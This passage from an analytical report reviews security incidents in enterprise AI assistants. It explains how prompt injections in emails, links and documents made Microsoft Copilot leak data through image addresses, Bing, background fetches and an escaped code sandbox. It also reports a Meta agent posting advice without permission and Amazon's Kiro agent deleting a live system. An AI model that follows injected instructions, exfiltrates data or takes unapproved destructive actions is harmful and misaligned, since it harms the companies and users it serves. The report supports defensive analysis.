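Rehberger also found that the policy differed between the applications that host Copilot. Some lists included test environments, and some entries seemed to contain the usernames of Microsoft employees. He concluded that Microsoft did not control the lists tightly and that the policy was not a reliable boundary for Copilot. He could only see the lists from outside, but their differences show that a test of Copilot in one application is weak evidence of how it behaves in another.

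Rehberger then combined this method of extracting data with Copilot's saved memory. The victim uploaded a document, asked for a summary and answered a harmless question at the end of it. The answer caused Copilot to save an instruction. In later conversations, whenever the victim pasted in a password or code, Copilot displayed a page that sent it to Rehberger's server. Varonis had already shown that an outsider could plant a memory in the consumer Copilot. Rehberger's attack worked in the business product and used the planted memory to keep leaking data.

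Microsoft reported the memory attacks as fixed in December 2025 and the main route for data to leave as fixed on 5 March 2026. Embrace The Red does not describe what changed in the preview. Rehberger suspects that Microsoft countered the memory attacks by training the model to resist them better and blocking more incoming content. Both measures would make an attack less likely but still possible.

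### SearchLeak

SearchLeak began with a genuine Microsoft link to Copilot's enterprise search. As in Reprompt, the link contained the attacker's question, which ran as soon as the victim clicked. Varonis was surprised that this also worked in the business product.

The question contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its subject line in the address of an image. Microsoft's output cleaning was supposed to make that image harmless by wrapping the answer in a block that the browser displays as plain text, but it added the block only after the model had finished writing. Copilot shows an answer as the model produces it, so by then the browser had already loaded the image and sent the subject line in the request.

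The domain list should still have stopped the request, but it permitted Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, and Microsoft's servers fetch the picture to analyse it. In this case, the address belonged to the attacker and contained the subject line.

Varonis's published example shows only a subject line leaving Copilot, but that line contained a security code. Such codes are often valid for a few minutes, long enough for an attacker to use one. Varonis also lists salary data, acquisition plans and other files as being within reach, since Copilot could search whatever the victim could open.

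According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft mitigated the flaw on its own systems, and customers did not need to act. The public accounts do not identify which of the three weaknesses Microsoft repaired. Varonis says the attack needed all three, so repairing any one would have stopped it but could have left the other two in place.

### ReLeak

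The team that found EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025, and now works as Cato AI Labs. It published ReLeak on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, and found three ways for an email to make Copilot send data out. The victim did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve an action.

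In one route, Copilot put confidential text into an image address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the text to an outside server. This closely resembles the last stage of SearchLeak, although Infosecurity Magazine does not say whether both used the same Bing function.

In another, Copilot created a document containing a web address with the stolen text in it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background processes fetched the address, sometimes after the chat had ended. Companies use such processes for tasks such as indexing new files or checking them for malware, and the press accounts do not identify which one fetched the address. The researchers reproduced the leak with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Link removal, output cleaning and the Content Security Policy all protect the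 displayed answer, but the data never had to appear there, so it would have leaked even if the user had closed the chat without reading it.

The last route used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run Python programs, for instance to calculate totals from a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, according to Punto Informatico. The researchers found ways around the block, and their code sent data directly to an outside server. Rubrik Zero Labs, a research team at another security company, separately escaped the sandbox through a different flaw.

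The sandbox flaw is the most direct of the three because a program that can open its own connection can send data without fitting it into an image address or needing a browser to load anything. A company that relied on the documented block would have had no reason to suspect that data could leave through the code interpreter.

Microsoft patched the sandbox flaw on 17 September 2026, the document flaw on 11 November and the Bing flaw on 15 November. When Infosecurity Magazine published its report, only the sandbox flaw had a full public record. The other two had reserved CVE numbers but no published details, which makes it hard to tell whether Microsoft fixed the general problem or only the routes Cato had found.

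### Whether the fixes reached the cause

Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, because an attacker's email could still make Copilot leak confidential data. They complain that Microsoft blocks ways for data to leave, while the model can still follow instructions in outside text, which was the original weakness.

Microsoft largely accepts the second half of that. In July 2025, two months after it fixed EchoLeak, Microsoft (2025) published an account of its defences, which it divides into two kinds. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to succeed. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but says that detecting every injection deterministically is still an open research problem.

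The first two layers of Microsoft's defense against prompt injection are probabilistic. The first, Spotlighting, marks text from outside sources, and can also put a special character between the words or encode the whole text. The second, Prompt Shields, is a classifier that detects injections.

Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed, and the third layer is meant to prevent harm when they do. Customers can use labels and policies to keep certain files away from Copilot. Microsoft also blocks known routes for sending data out and requires user approval for actions it cannot reliably block. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Microsoft compares this layer to the protections in operating systems that stop a memory error from becoming a successful attack.

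Nobody has a complete fix for the underlying cause, so the fact that it remains is a weak criticism of Microsoft. Rehberger argues that Copilot has access to private data and untrusted content by design, so the exit is the only part of the lethal trifecta that Microsoft can realistically control. If he is right, closing exits is the right strategy, and Microsoft should be judged on how well it has done so.

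Microsoft says that successful injections should not harm customers, and that when someone reports a flaw, it protects against the general class, including variants. Its record against that standard has since been mixed at best.

The clearest case against Microsoft involves Bing. The list of permitted image sources that Aim Labs published in June 2025 included Bing, and the report explained how a permitted service could forward data. A year later, SearchLeak sent data through Bing. After Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, Cato reported the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and one of those flaws also used Bing. Microsoft may have fixed SearchLeak by blocking an earlier stage of the attack, or Cato may have found another function on the same domain. In either case, a permitted service that forwarded requests was still available after two public reports about that kind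 of service.

The other cases are easier to excuse, because the HTML preview was new and a document saved to SharePoint leaks data by a different mechanism from an image in a chat. Still, a review of each new feature could have looked for these routes. The Next Web makes the stronger claim that each disclosure bypassed protections the previous fix was meant to establish. That claim is not well supported, because Microsoft has published too little about the fixes for outsiders to know what each was meant to do.

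Some evidence suggests that Microsoft's defenses have improved. In 2023, a plain image was enough to get data out, but by 2025 Aim Labs had to get past a classifier, link removal and a domain list. When Rehberger retried one of his attacks on the consumer Copilot, it consistently failed. The published record can't show how many routes for data to leave Microsoft had already closed. Cato sells security products and has a commercial interest in finding Microsoft's progress inadequate, although Microsoft did patch all three of Cato's findings.

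Cato's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Microsoft has blocked particular routes by which data can leave, but the published evidence gives little reason to think it has fixed the general problem, which is that some part of the system contacts an address the model wrote under an attacker's influence. The browser, Bing, a document service and a sandboxed program have all done this, and a rule for the browser doesn't cover the other three.

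Other vendors have tried broader rules. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a leak through links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. The rule is simple and deterministic, but users lose the links that let them check an answer's sources.

Rehberger says that Google's assistant and ChatGPT open a web address unprompted only if it already appears in a search index. An address the model has just composed from a stolen email will not be in the index, so the assistant does not fetch it. He did not think Copilot had a similar protection and recommended that Microsoft adopt one.

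He also warns that small amounts of data can still leak, and a calculation shows why. If the model can choose between two addresses that are both in the index, its choice tells whoever runs those servers one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, and

2^20 = 1,048,576,

so 20 such choices are enough to convey it. A contract of 30,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take about 240,000. The index rule makes it impractical to steal long documents this way, but a short code could still get out. Microsoft acknowledges the same limit for tools, noting that an attacker can learn one bit from whether the assistant calls a tool or not.

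A company could also restrict what enters the model's input. Reddy and Gujral recommend never combining email from outside senders with a user's internal documents there. This would have blocked EchoLeak at an early stage, and it would cover every exit. But it would also make Copilot less useful. For example, a purchasing manager who asks whether a supplier's offer matches an internal budget needs Copilot to read both documents together.

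### What "no known exploitation" means

None of these four disclosures reported a real victim. Microsoft told Aim Labs that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it found no evidence that anyone had used SearchLeak maliciously. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaws in all four disclosures before the researchers published their methods in full, so the published attacks no longer worked.

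Cato and Aim Labs can't see into other companies' Copilot sessions, so their not knowing of any victims is weak evidence that there were none. Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected by EchoLeak carries more weight, because Microsoft runs the service and can presumably examine its own records of what Copilot fetched. But Aim Labs, which relays the statement, does not explain how Microsoft checked.

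Customers would have had difficulty checking for themselves whether an attack had taken place. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft domains, and Microsoft's servers made the request to the attacker, so a company watching its own network would have seen ordinary traffic to Teams or Bing. According to Microsoft documentation from April 2026, which Rehberger cites, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, so an investigator could not have used the log to tell whether an attacker had planted a memory.

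Vulnerability databases don't settle the question either. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), a copy of the public data on Copirate 365, lists no public exploit and gives the flaw a 0.6% chance of exploitation within 30 days. The exploit listing is out of date, since Rehberger has published videos and a detailed walkthrough. The 0.6% figure is a forecast from August 2026, five months after Microsoft fixed the flaw, and doesn't measure earlier exploitation.

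Attackers appear to have tried this as well. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that they began using prompt injection against Microsoft's Copilots soon after launch, although it doesn't identify a successful theft. It also describes a new Microsoft protection that checks incoming email for injections. If Microsoft published how many it finds, and how many of those were written to send data out, customers would have a much better idea of how often criminals attempt what the researchers demonstrated.

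## Data exposed and systems damaged without an attacker

An assistant can also show data to the wrong person when nobody has attacked it. A filter that looks for injected instructions has nothing to catch in these cases. The data can do harm without leaving the company, for example if one employee learns what the others earn.

### Files that anyone may open but few have found

Oversharing means giving employees access to more information than their jobs require. Microsoft attributes most of it to configuration rather than malice. For example, a site may be open to the whole organisation, or a folder's permissions may no longer match those of its site.

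Companies could tolerate this for years because employees didn't know the files existed. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot, customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and "security happened through obscurity". Copilot removes much of that obscurity because it searches whatever the user has permission to read.

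How someone shares a file with the whole company affects whether Copilot can find it. At a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, a payroll analyst wants 30 department heads to check a salary spreadsheet in SharePoint. Entering 30 names is tedious, so she creates a link that works for anyone in the company and pastes it into the department heads' group chat. Of the 30, 24 open the file.

The link does not let Copilot show the salaries to all 5,000 employees. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), a file shared through a company-wide link appears in a person's search results or Copilot only after that person has the link and opens it. The article describes a test of this with a document about an invented camera. Copilot found nothing about the camera from a second account. After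 that account opened the link, Copilot used the document in its answer and listed it as a source.

In the salary example, Copilot can use the spreadsheet to answer questions from the 24 department heads who opened it. Before the company switched Copilot on, a department head who had forgotten the file would have had to search for it. Now, while drafting a job advertisement, she might ask Copilot what the company pays senior engineers and get an answer taken from her colleagues' salaries. If she forwards the link to her team, Copilot can also use the spreadsheet to answer anyone who clicks it. According to Microsoft's *Set expiration policies for "People in your organization" sharing links*, company-wide links never expire unless an administrator sets a limit.

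The exposure is far wider if the analyst stores the spreadsheet on a site open to "everyone except external users", a built-in group that covers the whole staff. All 5,000 employees then have permission from the start, without needing a link. Before Copilot, an employee could probably have found the file with an ordinary search, but few people search for salaries they don't expect to find. With Copilot, any employee who asks a question about pay might receive the figures.

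Microsoft warned in 2024 that users might think Copilot was exposing files that someone had in fact overshared. The mistaken permissions do come first, but an assistant makes overshared files easier to find, and so more likely to be read. If a company has made the same mistake on a hundred sites, switching on the assistant makes the files on all of them easier to find at the same time.

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. It doesn't say how many employees have read something they shouldn't, and such cases would be hard to count, since an employee who comes across a colleague's salary has little reason to report it. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a vendor's survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data.

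### Labels and data-loss rules

A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that a company attaches to a document or email. A label can also restrict who may open the item, even after someone sends it outside the company.

A label could stop Copilot from using a file's contents, but Copilot could still find the file through metadata such as its title, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025).

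Microsoft therefore extended its data loss prevention (DLP) rules to Copilot. Companies have long used DLP rules to prevent leaks of sensitive data, for instance by blocking emails that contain card numbers. In Copilot, an administrator chooses a label, and Copilot must leave items with that label out of its answers. The rule for files became generally available in June 2025. A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* gave June to September 2025 as the dates for extending it to emails. DLP rules can also stop Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains sensitive data such as a passport number.

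Permissions control which emails an employee may open, and the DLP rule controls whether Copilot may use those emails to answer that employee. A company might let an employee read a confidential email but forbid Copilot from summarizing it, because a summary is easy to paste into another document, where readers can't tell that part of it came from a confidential message.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked. The author sent an email labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. A user can still learn from this reply that the email exists. Microsoft says in its 2025 documentation that excluded items can still appear among an answer's citations,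 so a title such as "Closure of the Leeds office" could reveal most of the secret.

The rule also depends on the label, so a person or program would have to label the salary spreadsheet in the example. Microsoft plans to fill part of this gap in Cowork, a newer Copilot tool. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a new rule would exclude unlabeled items that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive. Microsoft's estimated release date is January 2027.

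### The confidential-email fault

On 3 February 2026, Microsoft reported in service notice CW1226324 that Copilot Chat was "improperly summarizing email messages". The messages were labelled confidential, and customers' data loss prevention (DLP) rules should have kept them out of Copilot's answers. The Stack suggests that the bland description is one reason the notice went largely unnoticed until BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported it two weeks later.

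Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the two folders, including incoming messages. That is plausible because a reply usually quotes the message it answers, so a user's own reply could expose confidential text written by someone else.

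How long the fault lasted is less clear. Customers first reported it on 21 January, 13 days before Microsoft's notice. Microsoft found the error and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to alerts seen by The Stack. On 19 February, 29 days after the first reports, the fix had still not reached the last affected systems, though many customers had it earlier.

The starting date in this timeline is uncertain. The Stack could not establish whether 21 January was the date of a faulty update or only the date of the first complaint, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked whether the error had always been there. If the error had been in the email rule since 2025, customers who relied on the rule went without part of its protection for months.

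Microsoft told several news outlets, including The Stack and ITPro, that the Copilot bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is credible for the ordinary case, because the messages were in the user's own mailbox.

Customers had set up the rule to keep the messages out of Copilot, not to stop employees from reading their own email, and Copilot summarised the messages anyway. Microsoft conceded this when it said that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience". It also said that "data protection policies remained intact", which can be true only in the sense that the customers' settings had not changed, because Copilot did not apply those settings in two folders.

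Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organisations, and Fox News reports that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected. A control on customers' live data is confirmed to have failed, which makes this more than a demonstration, but no customer has publicly identified anyone who saw something they were not entitled to see.

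Customers' public response was limited. Some reported the fault, and some later told Microsoft that the fix had worked. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that a support portal for Britain's National Health Service reposted the alert. Press coverage also mentioned the European Parliament's separate decision to block some AI features.

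Tony Redmond, who runs the Microsoft 365 for IT Pros series, told The Stack that the bug did not make labels and DLP rules a bad idea. His site still recommended the rule to every Copilot customer, but it also called for a full report from Microsoft and said Sent Items was an obvious folder to test. A check like the Project Bunny one needs only an invented project and a label. A customer could have found the fault by running one in each mail folder, without any knowledge of Microsoft's code.

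### Advice from an agent at Meta

In the Copilot fault, the assistant read something it should have ignored. At Meta, an employee exposed the data by following an agent's advice.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* relays the account from The Information, which broke the story in March 2026. An engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without the colleague's permission. An employee acted on the reply, and for more than two hours engineers had access to large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale.

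Meta confirmed the incident. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company said the data did not leak outside Meta. Public accounts do not establish what the agent recommended or whether any engineer opened the exposed data, so there is good evidence that the data was exposed, but not that it was stolen or misused.

Press accounts differ on how the advice reached the employee. ITPro and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* both report that the agent posted to a forum without approval, but they derive from the same original reporting, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Incident 1471* adds that the agent was reportedly similar to OpenClaw. Knowles describes an ordinary query to an internal agent and doesn't mention a forum. The difference matters for prevention because if the agent posted by itself, its operator lost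 the chance to read the advice before anyone else could follow it, while in a direct query only the employee who asked could have caught the mistake.

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, cite the Meta incident as one of three examples of agents harming the organisations that deploy them. They write that the agent's post exposed the data, but according to press accounts, nothing was exposed until an employee acted on the post. They call harm "direct" when the agent is its immediate cause, and "indirect" when an adversary has manipulated the agent. The incident fits neither definition, since an employee made the final change and nobody had manipulated the agent. It does fit their broader definition, under which an agent's action need only be a distant cause of the harm.

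A safeguard that checks only the agent's own actions might well have missed the danger. The agent's only known action was posting text on a forum, which looks harmless. The dangerous step was a change made under an employee's account, which the employee apparently had the authority to make.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched in July 2025. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts that engineers had let the agent make changes on its own, and it chose to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

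Amazon replied in a public post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, meaning a set of permissions that an account can use. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* quoted Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it acts.

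Amazon also disputed the scale, saying the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Decoder reported that the region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief and said that no customer had asked about it. Its post does not give a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

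The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. In its post, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both could be true if something went wrong inside Amazon without disrupting any service that AWS sells.

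The accounts of what caused the December outage are easier to reconcile than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was in use, and the newspaper's sources don't deny that the permissions were too broad. If the role had not allowed the deletion, Kiro's choice would have produced an error message instead of an outage. The engineer might also have prevented the outage by reviewing the plan, even with the broad role.

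Amazon told reporters it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but objects that in this case no person did. Supporting Amazon's claim requires comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive changes. Amazon said it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weak support without figures. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company had also set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. Even if agents make no more mistakes per task than people do, a company that gives them more tasks should expect them to expose more of its faulty permissions.

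Amazon's response is better evidence of what it thought was missing. It introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder reports that no such review had been mandatory before. Amazon does not explain whether the second person approves each change or only the access. If each change needed approval, a person would have had to approve the deletion before it happened. Approval of access alone might have caught the overly broad role, but an agent with a correctly approved role could still delete something it shouldn't.

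### Permission without a decision

Microsoft and Amazon both defended themselves by referring to what the permissions allowed. Microsoft said that users were already authorised to see the emails, and Amazon said that the engineer's role was too broad. Both statements are probably accurate, but neither company claimed that anyone had decided Copilot should summarise those emails or Kiro should delete that system.

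Permissions usually allow more than the people granting them intend. This caused less trouble when only people used them, because habit and judgement limited what they did. An employee may be able to open a payroll site but never think of looking there. An engineer who can delete a live system will probably ask a colleague first. A program that searches every permitted file, or that may delete a system to complete a repair, removes this informal protection even though the permissions stay the same.

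Goel describes the same gap in terms of authority, saying the risk begins when an agent has more authority than its task requires, even if every system around it works correctly. One scenario in his experiment had no attacker. The agent only needed to read and write files, but it also had a shell, a tool that can run almost any command on the machine. It used the shell in four of ten runs, though using a shell is not the same as causing damage.

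The confidential-email fault differs because the customers had decided that Copilot must not use the messages, and Microsoft's software failed to enforce that decision. Tighter permissions would not have helped, since employees need access to the email they have written. They would solve most of the problem with the salary spreadsheet, however, because 4,970 of the 5,000 employees had no reason to open it.

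The Meta incident is harder to classify because an employee chose to follow the advice, apparently without realising that this would show user data to other engineers. An approval step helps in such a case only if the approver can see what the change will do.

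## Passwords, tokens and interfaces around the assistant

Like any business software, an enterprise assistant has login pages, databases and interfaces that other programs call. It also stores the credentials it needs to reach a company's mail or customer records. A fault in one of these parts may let an outsider get the data without sending any text to the model. The clearest case of criminal theft involving such a product happened this way in August 2025.

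### What an access token does

A sales manager normally connects an assistant to Salesforce without giving it her password. She logs in to Salesforce and approves the connection, and Salesforce issues the assistant an access token, a string of characters that the assistant sends with every request. Most online services issue these tokens under a standard called OAuth. An access token often expires within hours, so the assistant usually also receives a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets it get new access tokens without asking her again.

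This is safer than sharing a password. The manager can cancel one token without disturbing anything else, and the token can carry fewer permissions than she has. But a service usually accepts an OAuth token from whoever sends it. The manager proved who she was, perhaps with a code from her phone, when she approved the connection, and Salesforce doesn't repeat that check on each request. As Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out, a thief with the token can keep getting in without stealing a password or defeating multi-factor authentication.

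A vendor whose assistant serves many companies may hold tokens for all of them, so a company with strong passwords can still lose data when someone breaks into the vendor.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to track their dealings with customers.

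The break-in began months before the theft. From March to June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep source code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that the attacker downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. The attacker also explored the Salesloft and Drift applications in those months, though The Hacker News (2025) reports that investigators found only limited reconnaissance there. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

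Google's threat analysts and its subsidiary Mandiant found that the attacker, which Google labels UNC6395, used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases, then searched the exported data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud or to Snowflake, a data warehouse. Google believes the attacker's main aim was to obtain these credentials.

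Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. That closed the route into Salesforce, but passwords in the stolen records still worked until the victims replaced them. Google therefore told victims to search their records for credentials, replace them and investigate whether anyone had abused them.

Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google repeated this on 26 August and corrected it two days later. The attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration on 9 August to open mail in what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

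Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, and 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true number of victims is probably well above 22, since companies have reasons to keep quiet, but some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

The theft is well established. Google observed it, the three companies notified victims, and some of them confirmed it. The evidence for how the attacker reached the tokens is weaker. It comes from Salesloft and from Mandiant, which Salesloft hired, and most press reports quote the same notice. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or what the attacker did inside its environment.

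Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, according to SecurityWeek. The break-in did start outside Drift, with a compromised code account, but Drift's cloud environment held working tokens that the attacker took and used to steal from Salesloft's customers.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone deceived Drift's model. A meeting scheduler with the same tokens would have exposed the same records. The case therefore has almost no bearing on language models, but it is strong evidence of what a company risks when it gives an outside vendor lasting access to customer data.

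### Acting under an employee's name

Nobody has publicly linked any of the next four faults to a theft of customers' data.

| Product | Fault | Within reach | Evidence of misuse | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ServiceNow's Now Assist (BodySnatcher) | Shared secret, and account linking by email address | Whatever the impersonated user could do | ServiceNow knew of none | One week after the report |
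| Paradox.ai's hiring assistant for McDonald's | Default password, and an interface that did not check permissions | Up to 64 million chat records | Paradox.ai found only the researchers' access | Login blocked within two hours, the rest by the next day |
| McKinsey's Lilli | Interfaces without a login, one open to database injection | 46.5 million chat messages, by the finder's count | McKinsey found no access to client data | One day after the report |
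| Asana's MCP server | Failed separation between customers | Some data of about 1,000 customers | No sign that anyone viewed it | Server offline for about 12 days |

BodySnatcher began with Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Employees can send it requests from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow, so ServiceNow has to check that each message comes from an approved service and identify the employee who wrote it. AppOmni's Aaron Costello found that both checks were weak in a set of connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The connecting service authenticated with a fixed secret that ServiceNow had shipped to every customer. ServiceNow then identified the employee by email address, without a password or second factor. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could send messages as that administrator.

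AppOmni considers the risk of this impersonation alone relatively minimal. At most, the outsider could have sent a human support worker a message that seemed to come from a trusted colleague, and the reply would have gone to an address the outsider did not control.

The new connections, which ServiceNow had created so that outside agents could call its own agents, made the impersonation far more serious. Costello found that a message could start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had never made that agent available in a chat channel. ServiceNow supplied every customer who installed the agent software with a ready-made agent that could create records of any type. In his demonstration, Costello got this agent to create a new user with the administrator role, then logged in as that user.

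The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but Costello was able to give it himself because ServiceNow had misidentified him as the administrator. Delegated access offered no protection for the same reason.

The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, has a severity score of 9.3, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. In the US record, NIST's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow classifies it as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the agent's excessive powers better than the faulty login. AppOmni, which has a commercial interest in the claim, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability to date. Costello's test supports the narrower claim that the agent turned a minor impersonation flaw into full control.

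AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. By 30 October, ServiceNow had changed the secrets and removed the agent from the demonstration. According to *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, but customers who run ServiceNow on their own servers had to install the update themselves. Red Hot Cyber quotes ServiceNow's advisory as saying the company was not aware of any exploitation against customers, though that assurance is weaker for the systems customers run themselves.

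Costello also warns that companies may have built the same weakness into their own integrations, which ServiceNow's update would not repair. He recommends requiring a second factor whenever a chat account is linked to a ServiceNow account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation step.

### Missing checks at McDonald's and McKinsey

Olivia is a chatbot that collects applicants' details for McHire, a recruitment platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use. Its maker, Paradox.ai, supplies hiring assistants to many large employers. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia. The injection failed, apparently because Olivia could give only preset replies, according to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's own staff and entered "123456" as both the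 username and the password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant.

The test restaurant's only employees were Paradox.ai staff, so the password alone exposed little. But McHire also had an interface that fetched an applicant's record by number without checking whether the requester was allowed to see it, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). The researchers' test application was numbered about 64 million, and lower numbers returned other applicants' names, addresses and phone numbers.

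The often-repeated figure of 64 million exposed applicants comes from that numbering. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai says that most of the chat records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit, though Paradox.ai gives no smaller one. The researchers downloaded seven records, five of which held personal data.

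Paradox.ai blocked the login less than two hours after the researchers reported it, and told them the next evening that it had fixed both faults. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's had ordered an immediate repair. According to Paradox.ai's records, nobody but the researchers had used the account since 2019. The company admitted that it should have closed the account and that its penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, had missed the faulty interface.

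Paradox.ai also described the fault as isolated, affecting no other client, but Krebs on Security (2025) found reason to doubt that the company's password problems were isolated. At the end of June 2025, malware on a Paradox.ai developer's personal device stole hundreds of passwords. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large clients, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on with a second factor since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's single sign-on password and a login cookie marked valid until December 2025. Krebs on Security doesn't report that anyone used these to take applicants' data.

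McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, also had interfaces that did not check who was asking. More than 43,000 employees can use it to search the consulting firm's research, analyse documents and discuss their work. On 28 February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall set an AI agent without a login to look for weaknesses in Lilli. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for over 200 interfaces, 22 of which did not require a login. One of the 22 was open to classic command injection against the database, because Lilli's programmers had protected the values that users typed in but not the names of the fields.

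CodeWall claims that within two hours its agent could read and change a live database containing 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and entries for 728,000 files. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* describes these entries as file names. CodeWall also mentions download addresses but doesn't report opening the files.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. According to CodeWall's timeline, McKinsey closed the open interfaces on 2 March, the day after CodeWall's first email. A person quoted in the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* said McKinsey also took its development environment offline.

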